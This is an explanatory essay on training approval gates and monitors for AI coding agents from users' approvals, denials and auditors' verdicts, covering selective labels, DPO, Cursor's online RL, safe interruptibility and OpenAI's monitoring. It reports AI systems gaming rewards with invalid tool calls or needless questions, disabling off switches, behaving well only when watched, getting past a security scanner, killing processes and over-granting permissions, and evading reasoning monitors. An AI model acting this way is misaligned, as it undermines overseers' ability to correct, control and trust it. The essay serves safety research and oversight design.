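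People who are careful in other parts of their work may still give unreliable approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so ignorance of the risks probably isn't the whole explanation.

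A denial is just as ambiguous. The developers in that survey stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for, none of which is necessarily dangerous. A user may also deny an action because it comes at a bad time. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees preferred to delete files personally even when the deletion was justified. In a log of that user's denials, such deletions would count as unacceptable even though the user then carried them out.

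Rejected code contributions often come without a stated reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined 654 rejected pull requests, most of them from coding agents, and found no explicit reviewer feedback in 67.9% of them. One agent, Devin, automatically withdraws pull requests after a period of inactivity, so some of these rejections may not reflect anyone's judgment. Asking users for a reason each time they deny a permission request would add little work, because they deny so few.

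### How approving everything scores 97%

Suppose 97% of the answers a company collects are approvals, the rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code in August 2026. A classifier that approves everything would then be 97% accurate, even though it never blocks anything.

The problem is worse if the answers contain mistakes. In this invented example, 220 of the actions were dangerous and the users refused 30 of them, about the same share as the testers in Anthropic's experiment:

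| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| User approved | 190 | 9,510 |
| User denied | 30 | 270 |

A perfect gate would block all 220 dangerous actions and allow everything else. Its decisions would match the users' on 30 denials and 9,510 approvals, so its accuracy against the log would be only 95.4%. A developer who chose between the two gates by accuracy would pick the one that approves everything.

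Giving denials more weight in training would stop a classifier from ignoring them, but it wouldn't correct the labels. Nine out of ten denials in this log concern harmless actions, so a classifier trained to reproduce them would mostly learn which actions annoy people.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A developer could avoid imitating users' mistakes by training the classifier on the outcomes of actions. However, the developer can observe outcomes only for actions that were approved at the gate. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls this the selective labels problem and gives the example of a bank, which learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan.

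When an approval gate blocks a deletion, no one learns whether it would have destroyed anything important. An approved deletion runs, but any damage goes unrecorded unless someone looks for it. Unlike a missed payment, which a bank will notice, a deleted branch might go unnoticed for months.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as *Y* = *ZY\**. For a gate, *Y* would be the outcome in the log, *Y\** would be 1 if the action does harm when it runs and 0 otherwise, and *Z* would be 1 only if the action ran and somebody checked the result. A harmless action that someone checked and a harmful one that the user blocked both appear as 0, so nobody can tell them apart from a log that doesn't also store *Z*.

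The problem doesn't arise for a classifier that only has to predict the user's answer, because the log contains every answer. Developers therefore have to choose between training on the user's answers, which may be wrong, and training on what they care about, for which the record is incomplete.

### Ways to fill in the missing labels

The simplest remedy is a random audit, in which someone examines a random sample of approved actions and records what each one did. This gives an unbiased estimate of how many approved actions were harmful, as long as the auditor can recognise the harm. It takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If one approved action in 1,000 is harmful, an audit of 1,000 will find one on average. Auditing deletions more often than other commands would find more harmful ones, and the auditor can still correct the estimate for the uneven sampling if they know how likely each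 action was to be selected.

Audits can't cover blocked actions, because there is no outcome to examine. A bank could approve some loans at random to learn how those applicants behave, but nobody should run randomly chosen dangerous commands on a live system. Some actions can instead be tried in an isolated copy of the system. Caper, the approval system of Wu, Chen and colleagues, does this, so even a blocked command leaves a record of its effects. The record may still miss harm that a command causes later, for example at the next installation or startup. The researchers instruct their approving model to look for delayed effects and not to treat a clean record as proof of safety.

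Another remedy is to have people relabel old decisions when they have more time and information. Reviewers should judge what was knowable at the time as well as how things turned out, or the classifier will be trained on labels that depend on information no gate could have had. If several people made the original decisions, the differences between them also help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a case might have no outcome because of one person's decision, but might have had one if somebody else had decided it. A company with strict and lenient reviewers could use these differences if it assigned requests to them more or less at random. This wouldn't work for a developer who answers all of an agent's prompts alone.

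De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using experts' decisions as labels when the experts consistently agree. This could work well for a command that every reviewer refuses for a good reason, but if they all wrongly approved a command out of habit, the classifier would treat their mistake as an especially reliable label.

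Weighting uses the observed outcomes to stand in for the missing ones. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that an action with recorded features *x* both runs and gets checked. The estimated rate of harm across all *n* proposed actions, including the blocked ones, is then:

(1/*n*) Σ *Z*<sub>*i*</sub>*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> / *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

If only one in ten force-pushes runs and gets checked, each checked force-push counts ten times. Redwood's researchers used the same kind of correction for their text filter, but they could calculate the probabilities from the classifier. With human decisions, the method needs two assumptions. First, every kind of action must have some chance of being observed. If users always refuse to delete databases, there are no observed deletions to weight. Second, among actions with the same recorded features, the harmful ones must be as likely to be observed as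 the harmless ones. This second assumption fails if a developer refuses to delete a branch because a colleague mentioned still needing it, and the log doesn't record that reason. The approved deletions would then look safer than the refused ones were, and weighting them would not correct the difference.

Finally, developers can keep denials out of training and use them as test data. There are too few denials to teach a classifier much, but after someone has removed those made for harmless reasons, developers can use the rest to check whether the classifier catches dangers that people caught. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions partly served this purpose. If a classifier caught 27 of 30 such cases, its measured recall would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 98%. But this test can't measure recall on dangers that users missed, so developers also need audits.

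### Storing lessons instead of answers

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that learns from feedback on completed tasks instead of from approvals. The model that performs the tasks never changes. After each task, a second model reads the full record and the feedback, and decides whether they contain a lesson that would apply elsewhere. It can save lessons about authorisation in a file called Permission Experience. One sample lesson is to check, before sending or publishing anything, that the recipient and content come from the user's request and not from text the agent has read. On later tasks, the system retrieves lessons that seem relevant and adds them to the agent's prompt.

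Unlike a stored "denied", such a lesson contains a reason, and a person can read it and delete it if it's wrong. Lessons may not mention particular tasks or tools, so that the agent doesn't memorise cases, and they may not teach it to get round a safeguard.

The system learns more slowly through its guard, a small model that classifies events during a task as safe or unsafe. Cheng and colleagues retrained the guard on feedback from the first 512 tasks, with a larger penalty for calling a dangerous event safe than for the opposite mistake. They then compared several versions on a sequence of 1,024 tasks from two safety benchmarks:

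| | Tasks with an unsafe outcome | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| SafeCoEvo with learning switched off | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| SHE, an earlier system that revises its own safeguards | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo, written lessons only | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| SafeCoEvo, lessons and retrained guard | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the written material, which includes Permission Experience along with general instructions, procedures and other lessons. The experiments don't test these parts separately, so Permission Experience's own contribution is unknown.

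The learning carried over unevenly to new tasks. On 200 tasks with planted attacks, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% without learning to 0% with it, and completed tasks rose from 2% to 88%. On 100 tasks from the other benchmark, which covers agent safety more generally, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% without learning to 23% with it. That difference of six tasks could be due to chance, and retraining the guard on all 1,024 tasks brought the rate back to 17%, but there is no sign that learning helped on this benchmark's tasks.

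SafeCoEvo also received much better feedback than a gate gets in ordinary use. The benchmarks' evaluators judged every completed task and reported whether the outcome was unsafe, so the system didn't have to infer harm from users' answers or wait for someone to notice it. A company using the method would need to produce such feedback itself, probably through audits. If the company relied on users' approvals instead, the system could draw a general rule from one hasty approval and apply it to many later tasks.

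## Training the agent itself on rejections

SafeCoEvo revised the lessons and the guard around an agent but left the agent's model unchanged. A developer can also train that model to propose fewer actions that someone has to refuse. A rejection can reach the agent in three ways. The program can return the refusal with a reason, which affects only the current session. The developer can store the refusal and use it as a preference or a reward when training a later version. Or the agent can receive a penalty whenever the overseer blocks it during reinforcement learning, as in the Atari experiments.

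### How agents respond within a session

Returning a refusal helps only if the agent respects it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on a simulated shop's tools, which can cancel orders, change addresses and exchange goods. Each model ran 100 cases twice from the same records, once with the user approving a request and once with the user rejecting it. No program blocked the rejected calls, so the outcome depended on the model. The researchers scored only the changes in the shop's records, not what the model wrote about them.

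None of the 300 rejected requests took effect, which puts the rate of carrying out a rejected request below about 3.7% for each model with 95% confidence. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved requests (97.7%). In most of the other seven cases the model asked for confirmation again, once because it had found a difference in price. Another 72 rejections came with pressure to proceed, such as an urgent delivery or a reminder of earlier consent, and the models followed all of them. These were explicit refusals in customer-service conversations, though, and Deng and colleagues don't claim to estimate how often agents override rejections in real use.

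Sometimes a rejection fails for reasons unrelated to the model, and training the model would not help. Of 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, four carried out the action after the user pressed "Reject". Three never checked the user's answer, and the fourth recorded the rejected request as approved.

An agent may also meet a denial that gives no reason. In *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), staff at the company Accomplish AI ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks while restricting their network access, files and privileges. The agents received no notice of the restrictions, and a blocked action simply failed with an ordinary error. These are the results for the 82 tasks that the researchers had shown to be solvable under the strictest settings:

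| Outcome of the run | No restrictions | Strictest restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. Runs that hit the network limits averaged 10.5 network denials each. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks and attributed nearly all of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code.

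Those workarounds stayed within the restrictions, so they aren't evidence of disobedience. An agent that receives an error with no explanation often can't tell whether the action is prohibited or the server is broken, and if the server is broken, a developer would want the agent to look for another route. Giving a reason for the refusal removes that ambiguity. It is unclear whether being given a reason is why the shop's agents stopped while the coding agents persisted, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

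### One denied call as a training pair

Suppose the agent in the earlier example proposes to delete every old branch on the team's server. The gate denies the call, and the agent instead lists the branches and asks which ones to delete. A developer can turn this into a training example with three parts: the session up to the proposal, *x*; the safer response, *y*<sub>w</sub>; and the denied call, *y*<sub>l</sub>.

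*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a common method for training on such pairs, known as DPO. It minimizes this loss:

*L*(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)) − β log(π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)))]

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response *y* after session *x*, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability under a frozen reference copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β scales the comparison, and E is the average over all stored pairs.

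If the two models start out identical, both logarithms inside σ are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the safer response and halves that of the deletion, the loss for this pair falls to about 0.63 with β at 0.1. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have more influence on the next update. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even if the safer response becomes less likely, as long as the deletion's probability falls by a larger factor.

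The pair is slightly artificial, because in the real session the agent asked its question only after reading the refusal. The developer moves the question back to the point where the agent proposed the deletion, so that the next version learns to ask first. Leaving the refusal in *x* would instead teach the model how to respond to a refusal.

The examples also need to contain tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested open-weight models on harmful requests and found that 33.6% of the harmful calls they made came with a written refusal in the same turn. Training on written refusals alone didn't solve this cleanly, because after fine-tuning on 80 such refusals and 80 ordinary answers, two of the models stopped calling tools for harmless requests too.

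Training on a log of denials can make a model excessively cautious in the same way, because the log doesn't record useful actions the agent never proposed. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) guards against this by including both needless refusals and invented tool calls among the rejected responses. A developer who trains on denials would also need pairs in which the agent should have gone ahead.

Some methods judge whole runs instead of single calls. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) has a language model compare two complete runs of the same task and choose the safer one, then converts these choices into rewards. A score based on the final state would miss the difference between a run that refused a planted instruction at once and one that followed it for several steps before stopping, if both ended in the same state. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*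 (2026) scores runs from 0 to 3, giving 0 to runs in which risky calls made without permission probably caused severe harm. It pairs two runs only if their scores differ by at least 2, which leaves out close cases. Neither method relies on users' denials, so users' habit of approving calls without reading them doesn't affect the training.

### Cursor's training on users' responses

The software company Cursor has published detailed accounts of training on its users' acceptances and rejections. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Cursor chose to train this model to make fewer bad suggestions, rather than train a separate filter to hide those that people would probably reject.

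In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor trains it with a policy gradient, a method that makes an output more likely in proportion to the reward it earned:

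∇*J*(θ) = E[∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*|*s*) · *R*(*s*, *a*)]

*J* is the average reward, and *a* is the model's output in state *s*. The estimate is valid only for outputs from the current version of the model, so Cursor deployed each new version to users and collected fresh responses. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mostly dropped suggestions that people would have rejected.

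The same reward would work badly on permission prompts. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, so an agent would earn an expected reward of 0.864 − 0.25, or about 0.61, for proposing one. To discourage those commands, a developer would have to raise the threshold from 25% to above 86.4%, which is close to the 97% of prompts that users approve overall. Even then, the reward would depend only on approval, so an agent could earn more either by proposing safer commands or by proposing dangerous ones that look routine.

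Rejections can be noisy labels too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes other edits. A pause to think or answer the phone can therefore be recorded as a rejection.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports applying a similar method to Composer, a coding model that also calls tools. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the share of the agent's edits that remained in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

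The training also produced two behaviours that Cursor hadn't intended. Cursor initially discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The other behaviour was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write couldn't be penalised, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it better to stop asking. The rate of editing would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

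Neither account mentions rewards based on permission prompts, but a developer who used them could make both mistakes. If the developer leaves denied calls out of the training data, the agent receives no penalty for them. If the developer penalizes only denials, the agent can avoid penalties by asking the user about every step, which brings back the prompts that the gate was meant to replace.

A single reward for a long run also gives little information about which call was wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct one call among hundreds. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point in the record, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong call a lower probability. Cursor then trains the model to match those probabilities for that turn when the hint is absent. If a gate returns a reason with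 a denial, that reason could serve as the hint, and the model would retain the lesson after the session ends. Cursor reports using the method for coding style and communication, among other behaviours, but doesn't mention denials.

### Learning while someone overrides

When an agent learns as it acts, an overseer's interventions change what it experiences. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside to keep it dry. A trip outside then yields an average reward of 0.5, ignoring travel time, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, which the operator didn't intend.

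They model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. If *I*(*s*) indicates whether to interrupt in state *s*, and θ caps the probability of doing so, the agent's behaviour becomes:

θ*I*(*s*) π<sub>INT</sub>(*a*|*s*) + (1 − θ*I*(*s*)) π(*a*|*s*)

where π<sub>INT</sub> is the policy imposed during an interruption and π is the agent's own. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, π approaches the best policy for a world in which nobody will ever interrupt it again. The robot would then keep going outside.

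Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this to any kind of override. They add one element to the Markov decision process, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a*|π, *s*), the probability that action *a* occurs in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, this equals π(*a*|*s*). An approval gate shifts probability from dangerous actions to safe ones. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes explicit that the agent chooses without seeing the result of the override.

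Whether an agent learns to avoid overrides depends on how its algorithm estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and the two versions of Sarsa below keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of future reward and, after each step, move it towards *R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*). The algorithms differ in which next action *a′* they use. Evolution strategies don't use these estimates; they try varied policies and keep what brings the most total reward.

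| Algorithm | Next action in the estimate | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one actually executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None | Yes | No |

The last two columns come from small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent will take the best next step whatever the supervisor does, so the switch doesn't affect them and the agent doesn't learn to disable it. Empirical Sarsa uses what actually happened, including the interruptions, so the agent learns to disable the switch. Virtual Sarsa is essentially the fix that Orseau and Armstrong had proposed for ordinary Sarsa.

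Ignoring overrides can stop an agent from learning that an action harms it. In the whisky test, drinking earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. The algorithms that leave the switch alone also fail to learn that whisky is bad for the agent, because they treat the random moves as one more override to ignore.

Empirical Sarsa avoids situations where an override is likely later, but it doesn't adapt its current action to escape an override. Evolution strategies can do both. In a third test, they produced a policy that behaved well only where the supervisor was checking. Q-learning earned less reward in that test, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because its attempts to exploit the reward stayed visible to the supervisor.

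These guarantees don't carry over directly to a gate, because the proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa require the agent to keep executing every action in every state, and a gate is meant to stop some actions from ever running. An agent that ignores overrides also learns nothing from them, so it would keep proposing the deletion.

The penalty *r\** in the Atari scheme teaches the agent not to propose blocked actions. But it applies only when the blocker vetoes an action, so the agent isn't penalized for dangerous actions that the blocker misses. Langlois and Everitt cite the agent that defeated its blocker as an example of a problem their analysis could help prevent. A penalty based on a later review of the harm would also apply to actions the blocker missed, if someone audited enough of what the gate allowed.

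Neither paper settles what happens with language models. Policy gradients, which Cursor uses, increase the reward the model actually receives, so evolution strategies are probably the closest comparison in the table. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a better policy can easily be made safely interruptible. DPO on a fixed set of pairs avoids part of the problem, because the agent isn't trying actions against the gate during training. But if a developer repeatedly deploys the agent, collects its denials and retrains it, each version learns from what the gate caught in the previous one, and the actions the gate missed go uncorrected.

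## Monitors that review whole runs and pass cases to human auditors

When a developer retrains an agent only on what its gate caught, something else has to find what the gate missed. A monitor can look for these misses because it reads everything the agent did in a run, including actions the gate allowed and actions that never reached the gate. The monitor scores how suspicious each run looks, people investigate the runs with the highest scores, and their verdicts can correct the monitor. Research on AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they work against their overseers, also uses monitors when people can audit only a limited number of cases.

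Reading the whole run matters because harm can build up over several steps, as with the invoice file that Hossain and colleagues describe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's own work in which a model got past a security scanner by taking steps that could each look acceptable.

### 100,000 runs and 200 audits

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs in a month, 100 of them harmful, and its auditors have time to examine 200. At 15 minutes per run, 200 audits take 50 hours, while reading every run would take 25,000. The company also has to choose the score above which the monitor flags a run. These invented figures compare three thresholds:

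| Runs flagged | Harmful runs among them | Harmful runs left unflagged | Share of flagged runs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 95 | 5 | 1.9% |

With 200 flags, the auditors can read every flagged run. They find 60 harmful ones, and nobody reads the other 40 harmful runs. A lower threshold flags 1,000 runs, including 20 more harmful ones, but the auditors still have time for only 200. They find 16 harmful runs on average if they choose at random, and the same 60 as before if they read the 200 with the highest scores. The lower threshold helps only if something that costs less than a human auditor can narrow the list first, such as a slower model that reads each of the 1,000 runs closely.

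### Verdicts on flagged runs only

After auditing the top 200 runs, the company has 60 verdicts of "harmful" and 140 of "harmless". A monitor retrained on these verdicts can learn to avoid its false alarms, but the verdicts don't cover the 40 harmful runs it missed. If the developer labels all unaudited runs as harmless, those 40 are mislabeled in the training data. Auditors may then confirm 50% of the monitor's flags instead of 30%, so it appears to improve even though it misses at least as many harmful runs as before.

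This resembles the selective labels problem at an approval gate, but it is easier to fix because these runs have all finished and the auditors could read any of them. The auditors can reduce the bias by also reading a random sample of the runs that the monitor didn't flag.

A random sample usually reveals common failures. If 5% of unflagged runs contain a kind of failure that the monitor doesn't recognise, 50 random audits have a 92% chance of including at least one. Rare failures are much harder to find this way. If 40 of the 99,800 unflagged runs were harmful, 50 audits would find one only about 2% of the time. Finding none would also be weak evidence of safety, since the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate would still be almost 6%, or about 5,800 harmful runs.

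Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling most heavily just below the threshold. In the table, the 800 runs ranked from 201 to 1,000 contain 20 harmful ones, so 50 random audits there would find at least one about 70% of the time. Some audits should still go to the lowest-scoring runs, because a monitor can give a harmful run a very low score. Mixing flagged and random runs without telling the auditors which are which would also help, since people who know a monitor flagged a run may expect to find a fault.

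### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI built the model in its July account to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. The company restored limited access with further alignment training, new tests based on the failures, and a monitor that reads the run as it unfolds. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false. This makes the user the auditor, who knows the task well but may be impatient to see it finished.

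To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity, but it doesn't say how many actions were caught or missed. The test also used only misbehaviour that somebody had already noticed, so it has the same bias as an audit of flagged runs. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access, but that depends on what its monitoring could detect.

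One of the low-severity misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. An auditor who graded the action by its outcome would judge it mildly, and a monitor trained on that judgment could learn to ignore the same command when it works.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August, after an incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring had previously focused on internal use and reinforcement learning of the most capable models, and did not cover every run with tools. The expanded system had to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August, it also had to cover all other tool use by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship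 model.

The system narrows the list in stages. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more computation and examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers.

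OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. The most urgent alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after detection, which is as long as the model in the July account needed to find a weakness in its sandbox.

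When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to customers who use the model with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, but that harm may occur before it does. Some requests from outside software arrive without an identifier that links them to earlier ones. The monitor still checks each of these requests, but it can't combine them into a complete run or pause the conversation automatically, so it loses much of its advantage over a gate that judges actions one at a time.

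### Flags from 54,218 simulated tasks

The system card also describes a simulation that gives some idea of how many flags such monitoring produces. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, cut each conversation off at the final turn, and had Sol and Astra each complete that turn with simulated tools. A monitor then rated each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 means behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has seen level 4 only in false alarms and in synthetic tests of the monitor.

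| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 flags (0.135% of tasks) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |

At Astra's rates, 100,000 tasks would produce about 63 flags at level 3 and 13,600 at levels 1 and 2. A team with 200 audits could review every level 3 flag and use the remaining 137 audits on about 1% of the milder ones. This division would make sense only if the monitor rated severity accurately. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage covertly, the monitoring system sometimes failed to give the case a high enough priority to page the security team. A case can therefore escape human attention even if the monitor detects it.

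The published examples at level 3 mostly resemble overeagerness. While investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another task, the user asked for a helper that would run hourly to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave it far more permissions than it needed and turned off approval for its actions. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 34 severe flags people confirmed, so the figures reflect the monitor's judgments more than auditors' findings.

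The simulation was also imperfect. When a judging model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

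### Prompted models and trained monitors

OpenAI doesn't document training any of these monitors on auditors' verdicts. For some of its research tests, it describes the monitor as a general-purpose model with a prompt. In one, GPT-5.4 Thinking checks whether a model's awareness of oversight influenced its behaviour. The classifiers that inspect internal activity must have learned from examples, but OpenAI doesn't explain who labelled them. It also has a specially trained model that looks for misuse by customers, but doesn't say that model was trained on auditors' verdicts.

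People's verdicts influence the monitoring in other ways. After a security alert about Codex, OpenAI's security team decides whether the agent's behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a real threat. For the long-running model, OpenAI turned known failures into tests and adjusted the safeguards to interrupt users less often. Users who dismiss false alarms provide evidence for that adjustment, but their dismissals can't show whether the safeguards now miss more problems.

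Training a monitor on auditors' verdicts is still mostly a proposal for agents in ordinary use. SafeCoEvo's retrained guard comes close, but its feedback came from benchmarks that gave a verdict on every task, so the method didn't have to work with a small audit budget or with verdicts only on flagged runs.

### Monitoring the agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it can sometimes tell a deliberate failure from an honest mistake when the actions look the same. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only the actions.

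OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with Astra in September 2026, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. Much of the difference is because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. It can also do more without writing. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have met some of the problems in training.

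Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave the models rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. This doesn't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary use. When told to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

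These findings make the fall in severe flags harder to interpret, because OpenAI's monitor judged misalignment from the written reasoning. A model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Astra probably did behave better than Sol, since it caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 3.4% of simulated workplace cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. But the simulation can't show how much of the fall in flags came from better behaviour.

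Astra's design also alarmed several safety experts, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had used looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes anything. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It has also released some of its monitoring tests so that other developers can measure whether their models are becoming harder to monitor.

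Training can also make reasoning less informative. In reinforcement learning, a grader is a model that scores runs to help determine the reward. If it penalises suspicious reasoning, the agent may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while acting as before. In September, OpenAI said it was fairly confident that Astra's training involved "no significant direct CoT grading pressures" (CoT means chain of thought). This leaves open the possibility that some graders saw the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

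The same risk limits how developers can use auditors' verdicts. A verdict based partly on an agent's reasoning can help train the monitor, but if the developer also uses it to penalise the agent, the agent may learn to write reasoning that auditors don't object to. The developer could penalise the agent only for what auditors can establish from its actions. That would keep the reasoning useful as evidence, but the agent would receive no penalty when only its reasoning revealed the problem.

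## Why a blocker trained on past vetoes transfers poorly to language agents

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes training its approval gate on users' vetoes. The Atari blocker had shown in 2017 that a few hours of vetoes could be enough, and people who use coding agents approve or refuse commands all day, so the labels would seem to cost nothing. Comparing the gates suggests why developers have preferred written rules:

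| Gate | What it receives | Source of its standard | How common danger was | What follows a block | Measured misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari blocker, Saunders and colleagues | One game frame and the proposed move | A researcher's vetoes over 4.5 hours | 1 in 166 observations in Pong | A fixed safe move or a new choice | None in two games; one death per 10,000 frames in Road Runner |
| Text filter, Ziegler and colleagues | Three sentences and a proposed fourth | Contractors' labels | 1 in 42 sentences | Another sentence | 2 of 2,447 injuries |
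| Permission predictor, Wu, Yang and colleagues | A data request and the user's earlier answers | Users' own answers | 31% of test answers were refusals | The agent goes without the data | 15.2% of refusals |
| People at prompts, Anthropic | The text of a command | Each tester's judgment | One planted command per session | The agent looks for another way | 86.4% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Written rules | Unknown | The agent looks for another way | 17% of 52 real cases |
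| Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues | Messages, tool calls and their output | A written policy | 7 denials in 720 reviews | The agent looks for another way | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions |
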